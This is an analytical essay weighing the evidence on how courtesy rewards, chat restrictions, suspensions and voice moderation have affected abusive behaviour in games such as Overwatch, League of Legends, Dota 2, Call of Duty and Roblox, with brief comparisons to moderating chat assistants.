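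The 40 percent drop in disruptive behavior in Overwatch had several possible causes besides endorsements. Blizzard released Looking for Group on the same day, and Kaplan credited both features. Engadget's *'Overwatch' endorsements reduced toxic behavior by 40 percent* (2019) also mentions penalties for leaving matches early. Clayton's *“Disruptive behaviour” dropped 40 per cent after Overwatch introduced endorsements* describes warnings to players who had accumulated verified reports. Blizzard was also thanking the people who reported them. By April 2019, it was using machine learning to check reports of abusive chat. Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, later credited that system with an "incredible decrease" in toxic text chat, according to PC Gamer's *Overwatch toxicity has seen an 'incredible decrease' thanks to machine learning*. So Blizzard credited both courtesy rewards and faster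 penalties with improvements in the same game, and its figures don't separate their effects.

The group finder could have lowered the number of bad matches without improving anyone's behaviour. If 120 abusive players are spread over 120 matches, one in each, all 120 matches contain abuse. If friendlier players then form their own teams and the abusive ones end up two to a match, only 60 matches do. There are still 120 abusive players, but the company can report a 50% fall in matches with abuse. Sorting can't explain Kaplan's other figure, the drop in the share of players who were abusive. It is a more serious problem for Miller's 40%, because that figure counts only matches.

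Abuse in a game can also fall because abusive players leave, though they may carry on in another game. Worse, it can fall because the targets of abuse go quiet. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer had played Overwatch for more than 600 hours without once speaking aloud to strangers, and often switched off the voice chat because of what teammates said about women. If more women did the same, there would be fewer sexist replies to count.

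The appeal of a new feature could easily explain a fall within a week, as in League, but less easily one that Blizzard still reported nine months after the launch. Players leaving could plausibly explain a fall over nine months, but is a poor explanation for a sudden change in the first week.

A control group would deal with most of these problems. The company would give the feature to randomly chosen players and compare them with players who did not yet have it. Both groups would experience the same holidays, game updates and penalties. Because players influence one another, assigning whole regions or servers would be better, so that people without the feature rarely met people who had it. Riot called Honor "one of the largest experiments ever conducted at Riot", but its post compared reports only with their earlier level.

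There is still some evidence that the rewards reduced abuse. Abuse fell soon after the launch in two games, and Blizzard found a decline in both regions it reported. Psychology of Games also cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange, which pooled studies of situations where people gain by being selfish but do better as a group if they cooperate. Rewards and punishments were about equally effective at getting people to cooperate. A modest effect from Honor and endorsements is therefore believable, but the evidence falls well short of showing that endorsements alone removed 40% of disruptive matches.

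### Later figures

Riot rebuilt Honor in June 2017, having decided that the old version "lacks depth", according to PC Gamer's *League of Legends' Honor system is getting a 'significant overhaul'*. Each player now had one vote per match, which had to go to a teammate. Levels and free loot replaced the old badges. Surrender at 20's *Honor Update Delivers New Rewards* (2017) explains that players who received no honours would still move up, but more slowly, so the system also rewarded people for staying out of trouble. The only large number Riot released was for use of the system. Riot Games' *Ask Riot* (2017) said players had received more than 56 million honours in the first couple of weeks. This figure doesn't measure abuse, because a player can give an honour and insult someone in the same match.

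In 2022, TimTamMonster wrote that players felt better about one another's behaviour after Riot added a new in-game reward, but gave no figures. In a 2024 announcement, Riot Games admitted that players were still often honouring others for skill, and that withholding seasonal rewards from badly behaved players "isn't driving the kind of impact we want to see". It brought back honours for opponents and let players honour more than one person per match. In the same announcement, Riot reported that it had compensated players for more than 13.5 million disruptions, but did not say whether Honor had reduced abuse.

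The February 2025 version of Honor makes the effect of rewards even harder to isolate because it ties Honor levels to chat, according to Riot's patch notes, published in GameLeap's *LoL 25.04 (15.4) Patch Notes*. Players on the two lowest levels are serving a penalty and lose some use of chat, while those at the top get extra ways of signalling to teammates. Any fall in abuse since then could come from the rewards or the chat restrictions. Players now have four votes per game and 60 seconds to cast them, according to Nerfplz's *LoL Honor Guide* (2026). Riot does not appear to have published an estimate of Honor's effect on abuse since 2012. Inven Global's report on Riot's Seoul presentation of its results for the first half of 2026, *'LoL' Autofill Matchmaking Hits 91%, Dodge Rate Drops to 3%* (2026), led with figures on matchmaking.

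In March 2023, Blizzard's *Coming Together to Create a Playbook for Prosocial Game Design* credited endorsements in Overwatch 2 with helping to reduce disruptive chat by over 30%. The company did not give the period or the baseline. The figure doesn't show that endorsements had become less effective since the 40% claim, because that claim covered all kinds of disruptive behaviour, not just chat.

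Blizzard has also kept adjusting the rules. It stopped players from endorsing opponents in Overwatch 2. D'Onofrio reported in *Blizzard Aims To Promote Positive Player Communication With Overwatch 2's Defense Matrix* that a later update made endorsement levels fall more slowly and let players endorse their friends. Players had asked for endorsements to matter more, but endorsements from friends are also the easiest to trade. In *Protecting Play*, Blizzard's Chelsea Leah (2025) summarised how the company keeps matches fair and welcoming. The summary listed filters, silences, suspensions and bans as measures against abuse, but did not include endorsements.

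## Company figures on restricting chat

Game companies have published more results for restrictions than for courtesy rewards. Some of these results come from tracking individual players after a penalty, which makes them more informative than a count of complaints across a whole game. But a player who avoids a second penalty has not necessarily become more civil.

Suppose a company mutes 100 players for a week and then tracks them for three months. It has to penalise 20 of them again. Of the other 80, 25 have quit or moved to a spare account, 15 still play but no longer chat, and 40 chat without abusing anyone. The company can report that 80% of the punished players reformed, although only 40% did and the other 40% left their accounts or stopped chatting.

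Teammates may not care whether an abusive player reformed, was silenced or quit, as long as the abuse stops. The difference matters for chat assistants, because a filter can block a model's harmful output without changing the model, and a model cannot leave as a player can. Any reduction in a game's abuse that came from players quitting therefore doesn't show what a chat assistant's developer can achieve.

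### Restricted chat in League of Legends

In February 2013 Riot announced a test of a new penalty for the players its systems rated most toxic. Khaw (2013) reported in *Riot Wants to Rehabilitate, Not Remove* that these players would be unable to write to everyone in the match. They could send their own team only a few messages, a limit that rose slowly during the match. To remove the restriction, they had to play a set number of matches without abuse.

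The Escapist reported the figures in its account of a talk Lin gave the following year. A player began each match with three messages and could earn more, up to a cap of five. The game showed how many matches the player still had to complete, and an average player left restricted chat after two to ten matches.

Riot explained why it had not simply muted these players in a June 2013 statement, which survives as League of Balkan's *Restricted Chat Experiment Results!*. Many other studios disabled chat completely, but Riot wanted offenders to decide each time whether to use one of their few messages on an insult. A player who types a slur has one fewer message for requesting help to defend a tower, and a player who uses the whole quota on abuse soon can't chat at all. A full mute protects teammates at least as well but gives the offender no practice in talking to them decently. Lin also noted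 that banned players just opened new accounts and abused people there.

After three months, Riot reported that adding the quota to temporary bans had led to 15% fewer players returning to the Tribunal, its player jury, within the month. Players who completed their restriction received up to 20% fewer reports. At the 2014 talk, Lin said that 71% of players improved their communication and received far fewer reports after one period of restricted chat.

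The message limit itself could explain much of the 15%. A player with only a few messages per match has little chance to get another Tribunal case, and the restriction may have lasted much of the month. The 20% is better evidence of reform, but it covers only players who completed the restriction. It leaves out those who quit, changed accounts or kept abusing people until they gave up, and "up to" suggests that some groups improved less.

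The 71% figure has a different weakness, which is regression to the mean. Riot restricted players when their conduct was at its worst, and people who behave unusually badly for a fortnight tend to return to normal even if nobody intervenes. This should be common in a game where most abuse comes from ordinary players having a bad day, but less common among the habitual offenders Riot was targeting.

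Few players were also under chat restriction. Sacco (2014), in *Riot*, reported that the company reviewed about 11,150 players in Western Europe and found that 0.84% of them, roughly 94 people, had restricted chat. Kotaku Australia quoted a Wired feature that attributed roughly 13% of the abuse to persistent offenders, which is higher than the 5% in Scientific American but still small. Any large effect on the game therefore had to come from changes in other players' behavior, perhaps because they feared the same penalty or had fewer insults to answer.

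At the end of 2014, Riot also gave extra in-game currency to players who had finished the season without a chat restriction or suspension. Players were rewarded for avoiding restrictions from then on, so later changes in League's chat could be due to the restrictions or the rewards.

### Telling punished players what they did

When Riot began studying bans, its emails to banned players did not explain the reason for the ban. According to the Wired feature, some players received more reports per day after a ban than before it. Riot responded with "reform cards", which described the offence.

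Scientific American reported that 50% of banned players avoided another punishable offence over the next three months when they were told only what kind of behaviour had led to the ban. The figure was 70% when the card also included the Tribunal's judgements and the offending chat. Half a year earlier, MIT Technology Review had reported the second figure as 65%.

The cards could arrive two weeks to a month after the offence. Riot used the data it had collected to train software that could judge chat without a jury. Once players received feedback within five to ten minutes, the reform rate rose to 92%. Deterrence theory predicts this effect from a quicker penalty.

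The rise from 50% to 70% is some of the best company evidence that players reform. Players in both groups had been through the same Tribunal, and any of them could quit, go quiet or open another account, so these responses should have raised both figures by similar amounts, unless seeing their own words drove more players away. However, Riot probably had no simultaneous comparison group. Cummings (2013, *GDC*) wrote in his summary of Lin's 2013 talk that all banned players received the cards, so Riot was comparing them with players it had banned earlier.

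The jump to 92% is harder to interpret, because the new system may have punished different people. Game Rant's *Has Riot Games Successfully Reformed ‘League of Legends’ Trolls?* describes Tribunal defendants as players whom others had flagged continuously, whereas software can act on a single bad match. If 50% of habitual offenders and 95% of occasional ones stayed clean whatever notice they received, a system that punished equal numbers of each would have a reform rate of 72.5%. A system that punished nine occasional offenders for every habitual one would have a rate of 90.5%. Most of the improvement could then come from a change in who was punished.

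Automatic detection could also have lowered the figure. If the software caught repeat offences that players used to let pass, fewer people would have counted as reformed, and the true effect of quick feedback would be larger than it looks. But the software had trouble recognising sarcasm, according to MIT Technology Review, so a player who replaced slurs with sarcasm would probably have counted as reformed.

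Riot also used a looser definition of reform. Cummings reported that the Tribunal had produced 280,000 "reformed" players by March 2013, meaning players Riot had once punished who were now in good standing. That definition would presumably include players who had stopped logging in.

According to Lin, verbal toxicity in ranked matches fell by 40% after Riot switched on the automated system, and the worst abuse, such as hate speech and death threats, fell to 2% of all matches. Milder abuse remained common. Two Average Gamers' *Is League of Legends Toxic?* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in the European Journal on Criminal Policy and Research that coded 328 competitive League matches. Some form of toxic behaviour appeared in 70% of them, and insults in 34%. These figures are consistent with Riot's 2%, which covers only extreme cases.

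### Making chat with opponents optional

Riot also tested a restriction that didn't punish anyone. League originally let opposing teams chat with each other by default, and players often used this to taunt the other side. Riot turned this chat off by default but let anyone turn it back on.

In the week before the change, more than 80% of this chat was negative and 8.7% was positive, according to Reality Is a Game. A week after it, negative chat had fallen by 32.7% and positive chat had risen by 34.5%. If these changes refer to numbers of messages, then for every 100 original messages, negative ones fell from about 80 to 54 and positive ones rose from about 9 to 12. If the number of neutral messages stayed the same, about 70% of the remaining chat was still negative.

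Lin's team did not think players had merely gone quiet. Cummings reported that 46–47% of matches had no chat between the teams, both before and after the change. But a match with one message counts the same as a match with 50, so the volume of chat could have fallen without changing this figure. The rise in positive messages is better evidence that players had not merely gone quiet. Players leaving the game is unlikely to have had much effect within a week.

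Some players may not have bothered to turn chat on just to send a taunt, much as many offenders give up when an offence becomes slightly harder to commit. Lin's team also concluded that shielding people from abuse stops it from spreading, because a player who never sees the first taunt can't reply to it.

Even after the improvement, Riot was removing chat between opponents altogether, according to WIN.gg's *How toxic is League of Legends?* (2021).

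### Communication bans in Dota 2

Valve, which makes Dota 2, a team game much like League, chose the mute that Riot had rejected. GosuGamers' *Communication bans revised* reported that, after complaints and bugs in the first version in early 2013, Valve lifted every ban and gave banned players back the chat wheel, a menu of preset phrases. They could then pass on essential information but not type or say anything of their own.

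Valve explained the revised system that May in a post that Atlas (2013) reproduced in full in *Communication Reports*. Valve's data showed that players were more likely to quit Dota 2 if their matches contained abusive chat, while losing matches made no difference. Players could already mute one another, but they had usually heard the abuse by then, and the offender learned nothing from being muted. With a communication ban, offenders learned how other people saw them. Valve said many players who complained of unfair bans did not realise how they came across.

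The post gave these results after a little over a month:

- Negative communication had fallen by 35%.
- Of the players who received a ban, 60% changed their behaviour and received no further bans.
- Total reports had fallen by more than 30%, after Valve allowed for a cut in the number of reports each player could file per week.
- Fewer than 1% of players active in the previous month were under a ban.

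Valve's 60% covers a very short period, while Riot's 50% covers three months. A Valve player whose ban ended in the fourth week had only days to get another, and reports that arrived during a ban did not count towards a new one. Valve's figure could therefore be higher even if its bans reformed fewer people.

Silencing the banned players is unlikely to explain the whole 35% fall, because fewer than 1% of players were banned at that point and they would have had to produce a very large share of the abuse. More players had probably served a ban at some time during the month, so silencing probably contributed more than the 1% figure suggests. Still, much of the fall must have come from other players or from those whose bans had ended, unless abuse in Dota 2 was far more concentrated than Riot found in League. Some players may have reformed after a ban, and others who had never been banned may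 have become more careful.

In DotaSource's *Communication Reports*, where German players discussed Valve's post, one player intended to keep insulting people and switch to a second account if necessary. Another comment was that abuse late in the week had no consequences, because by then hardly anyone had reports left. If many players saved their abuse for late in the week, reports would have fallen by more than abuse did, and adjusting for the smaller weekly quota might not have corrected for this. These are two remarks in one forum, and nobody knows how common either tactic was.

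Valve replaced much of this system in August 2023. According to Hawk Live's *New Player Behavior System and Reports in Dota 2*, players can now report abusive chat during a match. Software checks the text immediately and, if it finds abuse, mutes the offender's voice and text for everyone until the match ends. Valve also removed the limit on reports and began telling players when their reports led to a penalty.

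The new mute extends to pings, the sounds and map markers that players use to warn teammates. A muted player can use a ping or preset phrase only once every 30 seconds. This still lets them share some useful information, but makes it harder to annoy a teammate with repeated pings. Players had anticipated that problem in the 2013 German discussion, where one joked that pinging on the map had gone up by 500%.

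Valve also gave each player a communication score of up to 12,000. A player loses voice chat below 8,000 and text chat below 6,000, and below 3,000 the 30-second delay applies to all remaining signals. The 2013 ban had no such stages. Valve does not appear to have published figures on whether abuse fell under the new rules.

### Voice moderation in Call of Duty

Voice chat is harder to moderate than text chat, because software has to recognise abuse in sound. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, began testing a system called ToxMod in North America in August 2023, and introduced it in most of the world with Modern Warfare III later that year. When the system detects an offence, Activision can mute the player in both voice and text chat.

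Activision had penalised more than two million accounts for abusive voice chat by January 2024, according to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report*. Only one in five users had reported the behaviour that its moderation system found. Company figures based on complaints, including several of Riot's and Valve's, may therefore miss most abuse.

Activision has published four sets of results since then, counting that one. Each uses a different starting point.

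| Date of results | Exposure to abusive voice chat | Repeat offending |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About −50% since Modern Warfare III launched, severe cases only | −8%, month over month |
| October 2024 | −43% since January 2024 | −67% since June 2024 |
| November 2025 | No figure | −43% in Black Ops 6 and −38% in Warzone since December 2024 |
| September 2026 | About −40% compared with similar periods of the previous game | About −16% on the same comparison |

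Players' exposure to abuse has probably fallen since 2023, but the total reduction is unknown. The three falls in exposure can't be multiplied to conclude that players now hear only 17% as much abuse as in 2023, because the first figure covers only severe cases, and the last compares different games over periods that may not begin where the earlier figures ended.

Call of Duty's October 2024 report also said that 80% of players who had received a voice penalty since launch had not offended again by July. Some players had eight months to reoffend, while others had only a few days. The figure also counts anyone who quit as not reoffending, and players could hardly commit another voice offence while muted.

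Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reported more than 8 million warnings and 8.3 million penalties since the launch of Black Ops 6. These numbers measure how active the moderators were, and they would rise with either better detection or more abuse. The report also noted a 46% fall in social media mentions of disruptive play in early 2025. People may have posted less about it because they met less abuse or because they were talking about something else.

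The latest results compare the first six months of Black Ops 7 with similar periods of Black Ops 6 and Warzone. Besides the fall in exposure, GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026) reported that the number of voice offenders had fallen by about 50%, but the number of repeat offenders by only 16%. Repeat offenders therefore made up a larger share of those who remained. For example, if there had been 1,000 offenders, 300 of them repeat offenders, there would now be 500, of whom 252 were repeat offenders, raising their share from 30% to about 50%.

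Most of the improvement therefore came from players who used to offend once and now do not offend. Punished players seem to have changed much less. Activision attributes the results to earlier detection and better moderation. Earlier detection may also have revealed second offences that the system used to miss. But a general fall in first offences looks more like deterrence, or a change in who was talking, than like the rehabilitation Riot described.

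At least one other change could have affected the comparison. On the day Black Ops 7 launched, Activision added a single setting that lets players control who may talk to them, including in public voice chat. If more players used it to shut out strangers, fewer would have heard abuse even if people behaved as badly as before. A smaller player base would also reduce the number of offenders, if Activision counted offenders rather than their share of all players. However, the company had been extending voice moderation to more languages and countries, which should have increased the number of offenders it caught.

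Muting someone also removes anything useful they would have said. Activision has begun measuring supportive speech too. *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure* (Kicevski, 2026) cites a study of Warzone by Modulate, the company that makes ToxMod. About 22% of players encountered at least one supportive voice interaction, and about 6% started one. Most players therefore encountered no recorded support from teammates, and less talking in voice chat could reduce abuse while making support even rarer. Activision has not said whether supportive speech rose or fell as exposure to abuse declined.

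### Time-outs and rewritten messages on Roblox

Companies disagree on how severe penalties should be. In October 2026, the Chinese company NetEase introduced tougher penalties for severe or repeated speech offences in its team shooting game Marvel Rivals (Kicevski, 2026, *Marvel Rivals Has Increased Speech Penalties and Pledges More Moderation*). Roblox, a platform where users, many of them children, play games made by other users, has tried to match penalties more closely to the offence.

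Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* for February 2026 set out time-outs from chat that last from five minutes to several days, depending on the number and severity of offences. Previously, minor but repeated offences led to a time-out of at most 30 minutes. Users in a time-out can still play games and sell creations, but repeat offenders can still lose their accounts. Roblox also sends minor offenders a short reminder of the rule they broke, much as Riot's reform cards did.

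Users who are timed out of chat can keep playing, so they should be less likely to leave or open a spare account than users banned from the platform. They may, however, be more likely to abuse people through other parts of the game.

In 2025, Roblox tested time-outs combined with warnings that appear in text chat as soon as a user breaks a rule. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reported 5% fewer messages caught by the filter and 6% fewer penalties resulting from abuse reports. Both reductions are much smaller than the 35% to 50% falls in other games. The measures differ, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that a warning or short mute alone could produce the larger reductions.

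Even the 5% figure combines the effects of preventing users from chatting and of improving their behavior. The filter counts messages users try to send, so hiding a message from its readers does not lower the count. But users in a time-out cannot try to send anything, which would lower the count even if their behavior did not change.

In March 2026, Roblox began using an AI system to rephrase profanity in chat. Its filter had always replaced forbidden text with hash marks, which could hide useful information along with the swearing, such as a player's warning to a friend about a monster. Now an obscene demand to hurry becomes "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the text has changed, and the original message still counts as an offence by the sender.

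Roblox has not reported whether senders swear less when it rewrites their messages, and no other company appears to have published results for a rewriting system. To find out, Roblox would have to count profanity in the original messages and compare users whose messages it rewrote with users who still got hash marks. It could not rely on the profanity that readers see, because a perfect rewriter would reduce that to zero even if senders swore as much as before.

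Rewriting messages could either reduce swearing or reinforce it. It shows the sender an acceptable way to say the same thing, which a mute doesn't do. But the rewritten message gets through, so a player who swears at a teammate still gets the help they wanted, whereas hash marks made the message useless. Behavioural therapists aim for the opposite, and Roblox must therefore rely on its penalties to discourage swearing.

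Removing profanity also does not remove hostility. A system that changes only the swear words could turn an obscene insult about a teammate's stupidity into a clean insult. Such a filter on a chat assistant would have the same problem, but the developer, unlike a game company, could also use its output to change the model itself. The developer could pair each original answer with its better, rewritten version and use the pairs in preference training.

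## Experiments and near-experiments in games

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with company figures because it assigns moderation measures to users at random. The largest published trials of this kind in games appear to be Roblox's, which varied the length of suspensions for about 774,000 users.

### Longer suspensions on Roblox

*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two trials that ran for 26 days in July and August 2024. All three researchers worked for Roblox at the time. The users were at least 13. Another user had reported each of them, and moderators or their software had upheld the report. Roblox left out the most serious offences.

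One trial covered 511,304 users who had committed their first offence in a month. Roblox suspended half of them for an hour and half for a day. The other trial covered 262,745 users who had committed their second offence in a month, and compared one-day suspensions with three-day suspensions.

In one trial, 27.0% of users suspended for an hour broke a rule again before the trial ended, compared with 25.2% of those suspended for a day. That is a relative fall of 6.7%, or 18 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 users suspended. In the other trial, which covered users on their second offence, a longer suspension of three days cut the reoffence rate from 47.2% to 43.4%. That is a relative fall of 8.1%, or 38 fewer reoffenders per 1,000.

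Quitting explains little of this. Users suspended for a day were active on about as many days as those suspended for an hour, and three-day suspensions reduced active days by only 1.7%. However, the trials counted any breach of Roblox's rules as a reoffence, so they are evidence about misconduct in general, and only indirectly about insults.

The benefit of a longer suspension shrank quickly. After the shorter suspension had ended but while the longer one was still running, reoffending was 33% lower in the one-day group than in the one-hour group, and 26% lower in the three-day group than in the one-day group. Three weeks after the suspensions began, the differences were 3.1% and 4.6%. The table shows the share of users who had reoffended by each point.

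| Days since suspension began | First offence in a month: 1 hour | First offence in a month: 1 day | Second offence in a month: 1 day | Second offence in a month: 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| 14 | 30.8% | 29.0% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| 21 | 38.6% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 60.1% |

The later rates are higher than the overall 27.0% and 47.2% because users joined throughout the 26 days, and Roblox could follow only the early ones for three weeks.

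Gleason and colleagues concluded that the effect lasted at least three weeks. But the rates are cumulative, so someone who was kept from reoffending on the first day can still count as a success on day 21, even if the suspension no longer influences them. Among users who had not reoffended after a week, about 13.0% of those suspended for an hour reoffended in the following week, compared with about 12.8% of those suspended for a day. For a second offence, the figures were about 25.4% after a one-day suspension and 25.0% after a three-day suspension. These calculations are rough, because the users followed for 14 days are not exactly the same people as those followed for seven, but they suggest that nearly all the benefit came in the first week, when the suspension was either in force or fresh in the user's mind.

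### Switching accounts

The early figures also show that many users got around their suspensions. Users suspended for a full day could not offend on the suspended account, so none of them should have reoffended during that day. But reoffending in that group was only 33% lower over that period than among users who could return after an hour.

Gleason and colleagues concluded that these users had probably switched to other accounts. Roblox could detect this because its software groups accounts that seem to belong to one person, and the trials counted offences on any of them. The trials would not have counted offences on accounts that the software failed to link, so switching may have been more common than the results show. Some of the apparent reoffences could also have been earlier offences that moderators reached late.

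This is a reason to distrust other companies' published reform rates, which may count players who moved to spare accounts as reformed. The Roblox trials avoid much of this error, and their effects are far smaller than those companies reported. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Roblox measured only the effect of lengthening a suspension.

### First offenders

Longer suspensions seemed to work best on first-time offenders. Compared with an hour's suspension, a day's suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among users with no past offences, 9.0% among those with one to four, and 4.4% among those with five or more.

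The difference between the groups almost disappears when measured in reoffenders per 1,000 users. For first-time offenders, the reoffence rate fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, or 16 fewer reoffenders per 1,000. For users with one to four past offences, it fell from 20.9% to 19.0%, or 19 fewer. For the most frequent offenders, it fell from 41.5% to 39.7%, or 18 fewer. A company that wants to prevent as many repeat offences as possible therefore has no reason to reserve longer suspensions for first-time offenders.

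First-time offenders suspended for a day spent 5.1% less time on Roblox than those suspended for an hour, which may give the platform a reason to avoid longer suspensions. The most frequent offenders played as much as before, but they may have had more spare accounts.

### No unpunished group

Both trials lacked an unpunished group, like a drug trial that compares two doses without a placebo. They show that the heavier punishment works slightly better, but not how well the lighter one works, so a one-hour suspension might prevent a great deal of abuse or none.

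For some users, though, the one-hour suspension took away no playing time. A suspension started when a moderator issued it, so the hour could pass while the user was asleep, and the user only had to acknowledge a notice at the next login. The one-hour group is therefore a rough stand-in for users who received a warning, and a full-day suspension still had an advantage of only 6.7% over it.

Research on social media gives some idea of what comparing a penalty with no penalty might find. Gleason and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which warning users that they could face suspension reduced their hateful language a week later. They also cite a study of Facebook in which deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking, while hiding them had no effect. This may be because people notice when their comments are deleted but not when they are hidden. If so, a restriction has to be visible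 to the offender to change behaviour.

### Fast and slow penalties in Call of Duty

*Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) used Activision's data on Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II from February to April 2023 to compare penalized players with players who had not yet received a penalty. The researchers considered it unethical to let abusive players go unpunished for an experiment, so they used existing delays in the company's moderation. This is a quasi-experiment, a study that compares groups formed by circumstances instead of by chance.

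Some players received a penalty on the day another player reported them. Others received theirs at least seven days later, and their behaviour in the meantime shows how offenders act without a penalty. The study included only players whose offence human moderators eventually confirmed, so false reports should not have affected it much.

The researchers compared the rate of reports against each player per match in the week before the original report with the rate afterwards. Without dividing by matches, a player who played half as much but was just as abusive would appear to have improved by half. They measured participation separately, as the share of days on which someone played.

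| Offence | Effect on reports per match | Effect on days played |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | −70.3% | −10.8% |
| Offensive username | −46.1% | −3.6% |
| Offensive text chat | −30.8% | −4.5% |
| Offensive voice chat | −25% to −30%, depending on the penalty | −12.0% |

According to the paper's summary, moderation lowers disruptive behaviour by up to 70% and participation by up to 12%. These figures are for different offences, cheating and voice chat. For abusive speech, the reduction was closer to 30%.

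### What the matching can miss

Players who get fast penalties may differ from those who get slower ones. Li and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating each player's chance of getting a fast penalty from nine gameplay statistics, including score, accuracy, deaths and distance travelled. They then used these estimates to adjust the comparison. The method works only if the statistics capture every important difference between the groups.

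None of the nine variables measures how bad the offence was, how much the player talked or how often they had offended in earlier months. Players with identical accuracy can still say very different things. Moderators might, for example, have dealt with threats before ordinary swearing, which would put the worse offenders in the fast group.

The waiting period may also have biased the result. According to the paper, moderation could be slow because a player first had to collect enough reports. Two players might each get one report on Monday. One then calms down, gets no more reports and receives no penalty, so the study leaves that player out. The other keeps abusing people, reaches the report threshold a week later and joins the slow group. If this happened often, the slow group would consist largely of people who had kept offending, and fast penalties would look more effective than they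 were.

Some penalties also reduce reports without improving anyone's conduct. Moderators replaced players' offensive names with generic ones, and could mute players who abused others in voice chat. These penalties remove the name or the voice abuse that other players would otherwise report.

In another comparison by Li and colleagues, players penalised within three days drew 41.9% fewer reports for text chat afterwards than players who had waited at least a week. This result is hard to reconcile with the first one. If unpunished players get 100 reports, a 30.8% reduction leaves about 69 after a fast penalty. For 69 to be 41.9% below the figure for slow penalties, that figure would have to be about 119, which would make slow penalties worse than none. The comparisons use slightly different groups and weeks, so this calculation is only a rough check. Late penalties may make players angrier,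 but it is at least as likely that the slow group contained more persistent offenders.

This weakens otherwise good evidence for deterrence theory, which predicts that penalties work better when they come quickly. The prediction may well be right, but the study probably overestimates the benefit of speed.

In the Activision data, stricter penalties did not reduce reports more than milder ones, which seems to contradict Roblox's finding that longer suspensions work better. But Activision's moderators chose the penalty and may have given stricter ones to worse offenders, which would hide any extra benefit, whereas Roblox assigned suspension lengths at random. The penalties also differed. In Activision's text chat, the stricter option was a penalty notice instead of a warning, while Roblox made suspensions 24 or three times as long.

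In voice chat, the stricter penalty did appear to drive players away. Players who received it, along with a notice that they had been penalised, played on 21.2% fewer days, compared with 6.6% fewer after the milder penalty. Their reports per match fell no further than after the milder penalty, so there was no obvious extra gain in civility among those who stayed.

### How much abuse one abusive player causes

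The studies of penalties follow the people who were punished and leave out anyone those people would have provoked, so the studies may understate what a restriction achieves. In a study of Call of Duty voice chat, Morrier and colleagues found that abuse spreads within a match and estimated how strongly it spreads.

They used the other players' conduct in earlier matches as an instrumental variable, something that changes how much abuse a player encounters but should have no other connection with how that player behaves. The first stage estimates how much more abuse a player hears when matched with people who have a history of abuse, and the second estimates how much more abusive the player becomes for each extra abuser heard.

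Software flagged only about 0.08% of players in a match for toxic speech. Hearing toxic speech from one opponent raised a player's own chance of using it by 13.8 percentage points if the player's team lost, and by 5.5 points if the team won. Hearing it from a teammate raised the chance by about eight points whether the team won or lost.

The figure for teammates combines two very different effects. In Call of Duty, friends can form a party and enter a match together. Toxic speech from someone in the same party raised a player's chance of joining in by 60 to 69 percentage points, compared with only about two points when it came from a stranger on the same team. If one person's abuse reaches five such strangers in each match, about one more player would join in over ten matches. Friends who join in may often be joking with each other or abusing someone else together. Toxic speech from strangers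 or opponents delayed a player's return to the game by 18 to 61 hours, while toxic speech from a party member caused no significant delay.

The method assumes that people with an abusive history affect others only through what the software recorded. Nobody can fully test this assumption. Such a player might also sabotage the match or say unpleasant things that the software did not flag, and the estimates would then include reactions to those things.

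Missing data may have inflated the estimates further. Because of a technical fault, the records did not show who had heard 34.6% of the toxic remarks. The method divides the increase in players' own toxic speech by the increase in recorded exposure, so leaving out a third of the exposures at random makes each remaining one look more influential. A true effect of nine points would appear as almost 14. Morrier and colleagues instead thought the missing data might slightly weaken their estimates. The evidence that abuse spreads is good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

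Even a smaller effect would be a reason to prefer filters to suspensions, because suspensions come after an insult has provoked replies. Courtesy rewards could have the same advantage if they persuade players not to start an argument, but no experiment has measured this.

### Riot's messages to players

Riot tested encouragement against warnings, though with messages instead of rewards. In late 2012, it showed League of Legends players short tips in an experiment called Optimus. According to Scientific American, Riot varied the colour and timing of 24 messages and compared the resulting 216 combinations with a control group that saw no tips.

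A warning that teammates perform worse if you harass them after a mistake reduced offensive language by 11%, negative attitudes by 8.3% and verbal abuse by 6.2%. The warning had a strong effect only when it was shown in red. A positive message about cooperation reduced offensive language by 6.2% and had smaller effects on the other measures. Cummings, who heard Jeffrey Lin present early results in 2013, wrote that a cooperative message on the loading screen worked when it was shown in blue but had no effect in white.

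Riot tried to encourage good conduct by showing players the question "Who will be the most sportsmanlike?" in red, but every measure of toxicity rose. Riot did not establish why. Players may have read the question as sarcasm, or the colour may have changed its tone.

The two messages differed in wording and perhaps in colour as well as in attitude, so the 11% and the 6.2% do not establish that warnings work nearly twice as well as encouragement. Chance may also have affected the published results. With 216 combinations and three measures of toxicity, there are 648 possible comparisons with the control group. Even if none of the messages had any effect, about 32 comparisons would pass the usual test of statistical significance, because one in 20 does so by chance. Riot published only a handful of its results, and if it chose the most striking ones, they would tend to be those that chance had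 favoured.

Kotaku reported that Riot had looked at 10 million matches, or about 46,000 for each combination and the control if Riot divided them evenly. That should be enough to detect fairly small effects, so the 11% is unlikely to be pure luck. But Lin found the improvements too modest and short-lived to change the game's culture.

Riot attributed the messages' effect to priming, the idea that a brief cue can influence what people do next without their thinking about it. Lin cited research in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly, a result that other psychologists later struggled to reproduce. But the effect can be explained without priming, since a player who reads that harassing a teammate makes the team play worse has learned a practical reason not to do it.

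### Nudges that increased harmless engagement

An experiment outside games gave less hopeful results about messages. *Are Nudges Effective At Promoting Prosocial Behavior Online?* describes how researchers at the University of Milan-Bicocca showed more than 4,000 Americans a copy of Facebook's news feed. Some participants saw no message. The rest saw one of seven nudges, which included reminders of social norms, suggestions to cool down and appeals to empathy or reputation. Everyone then looked at 14 posts, some of them hateful.

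None of the seven nudges reduced engagement with the hateful posts, but participants who had seen a nudge engaged more with the harmless ones. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder for them to select favourable results afterwards, something Riot could have done.

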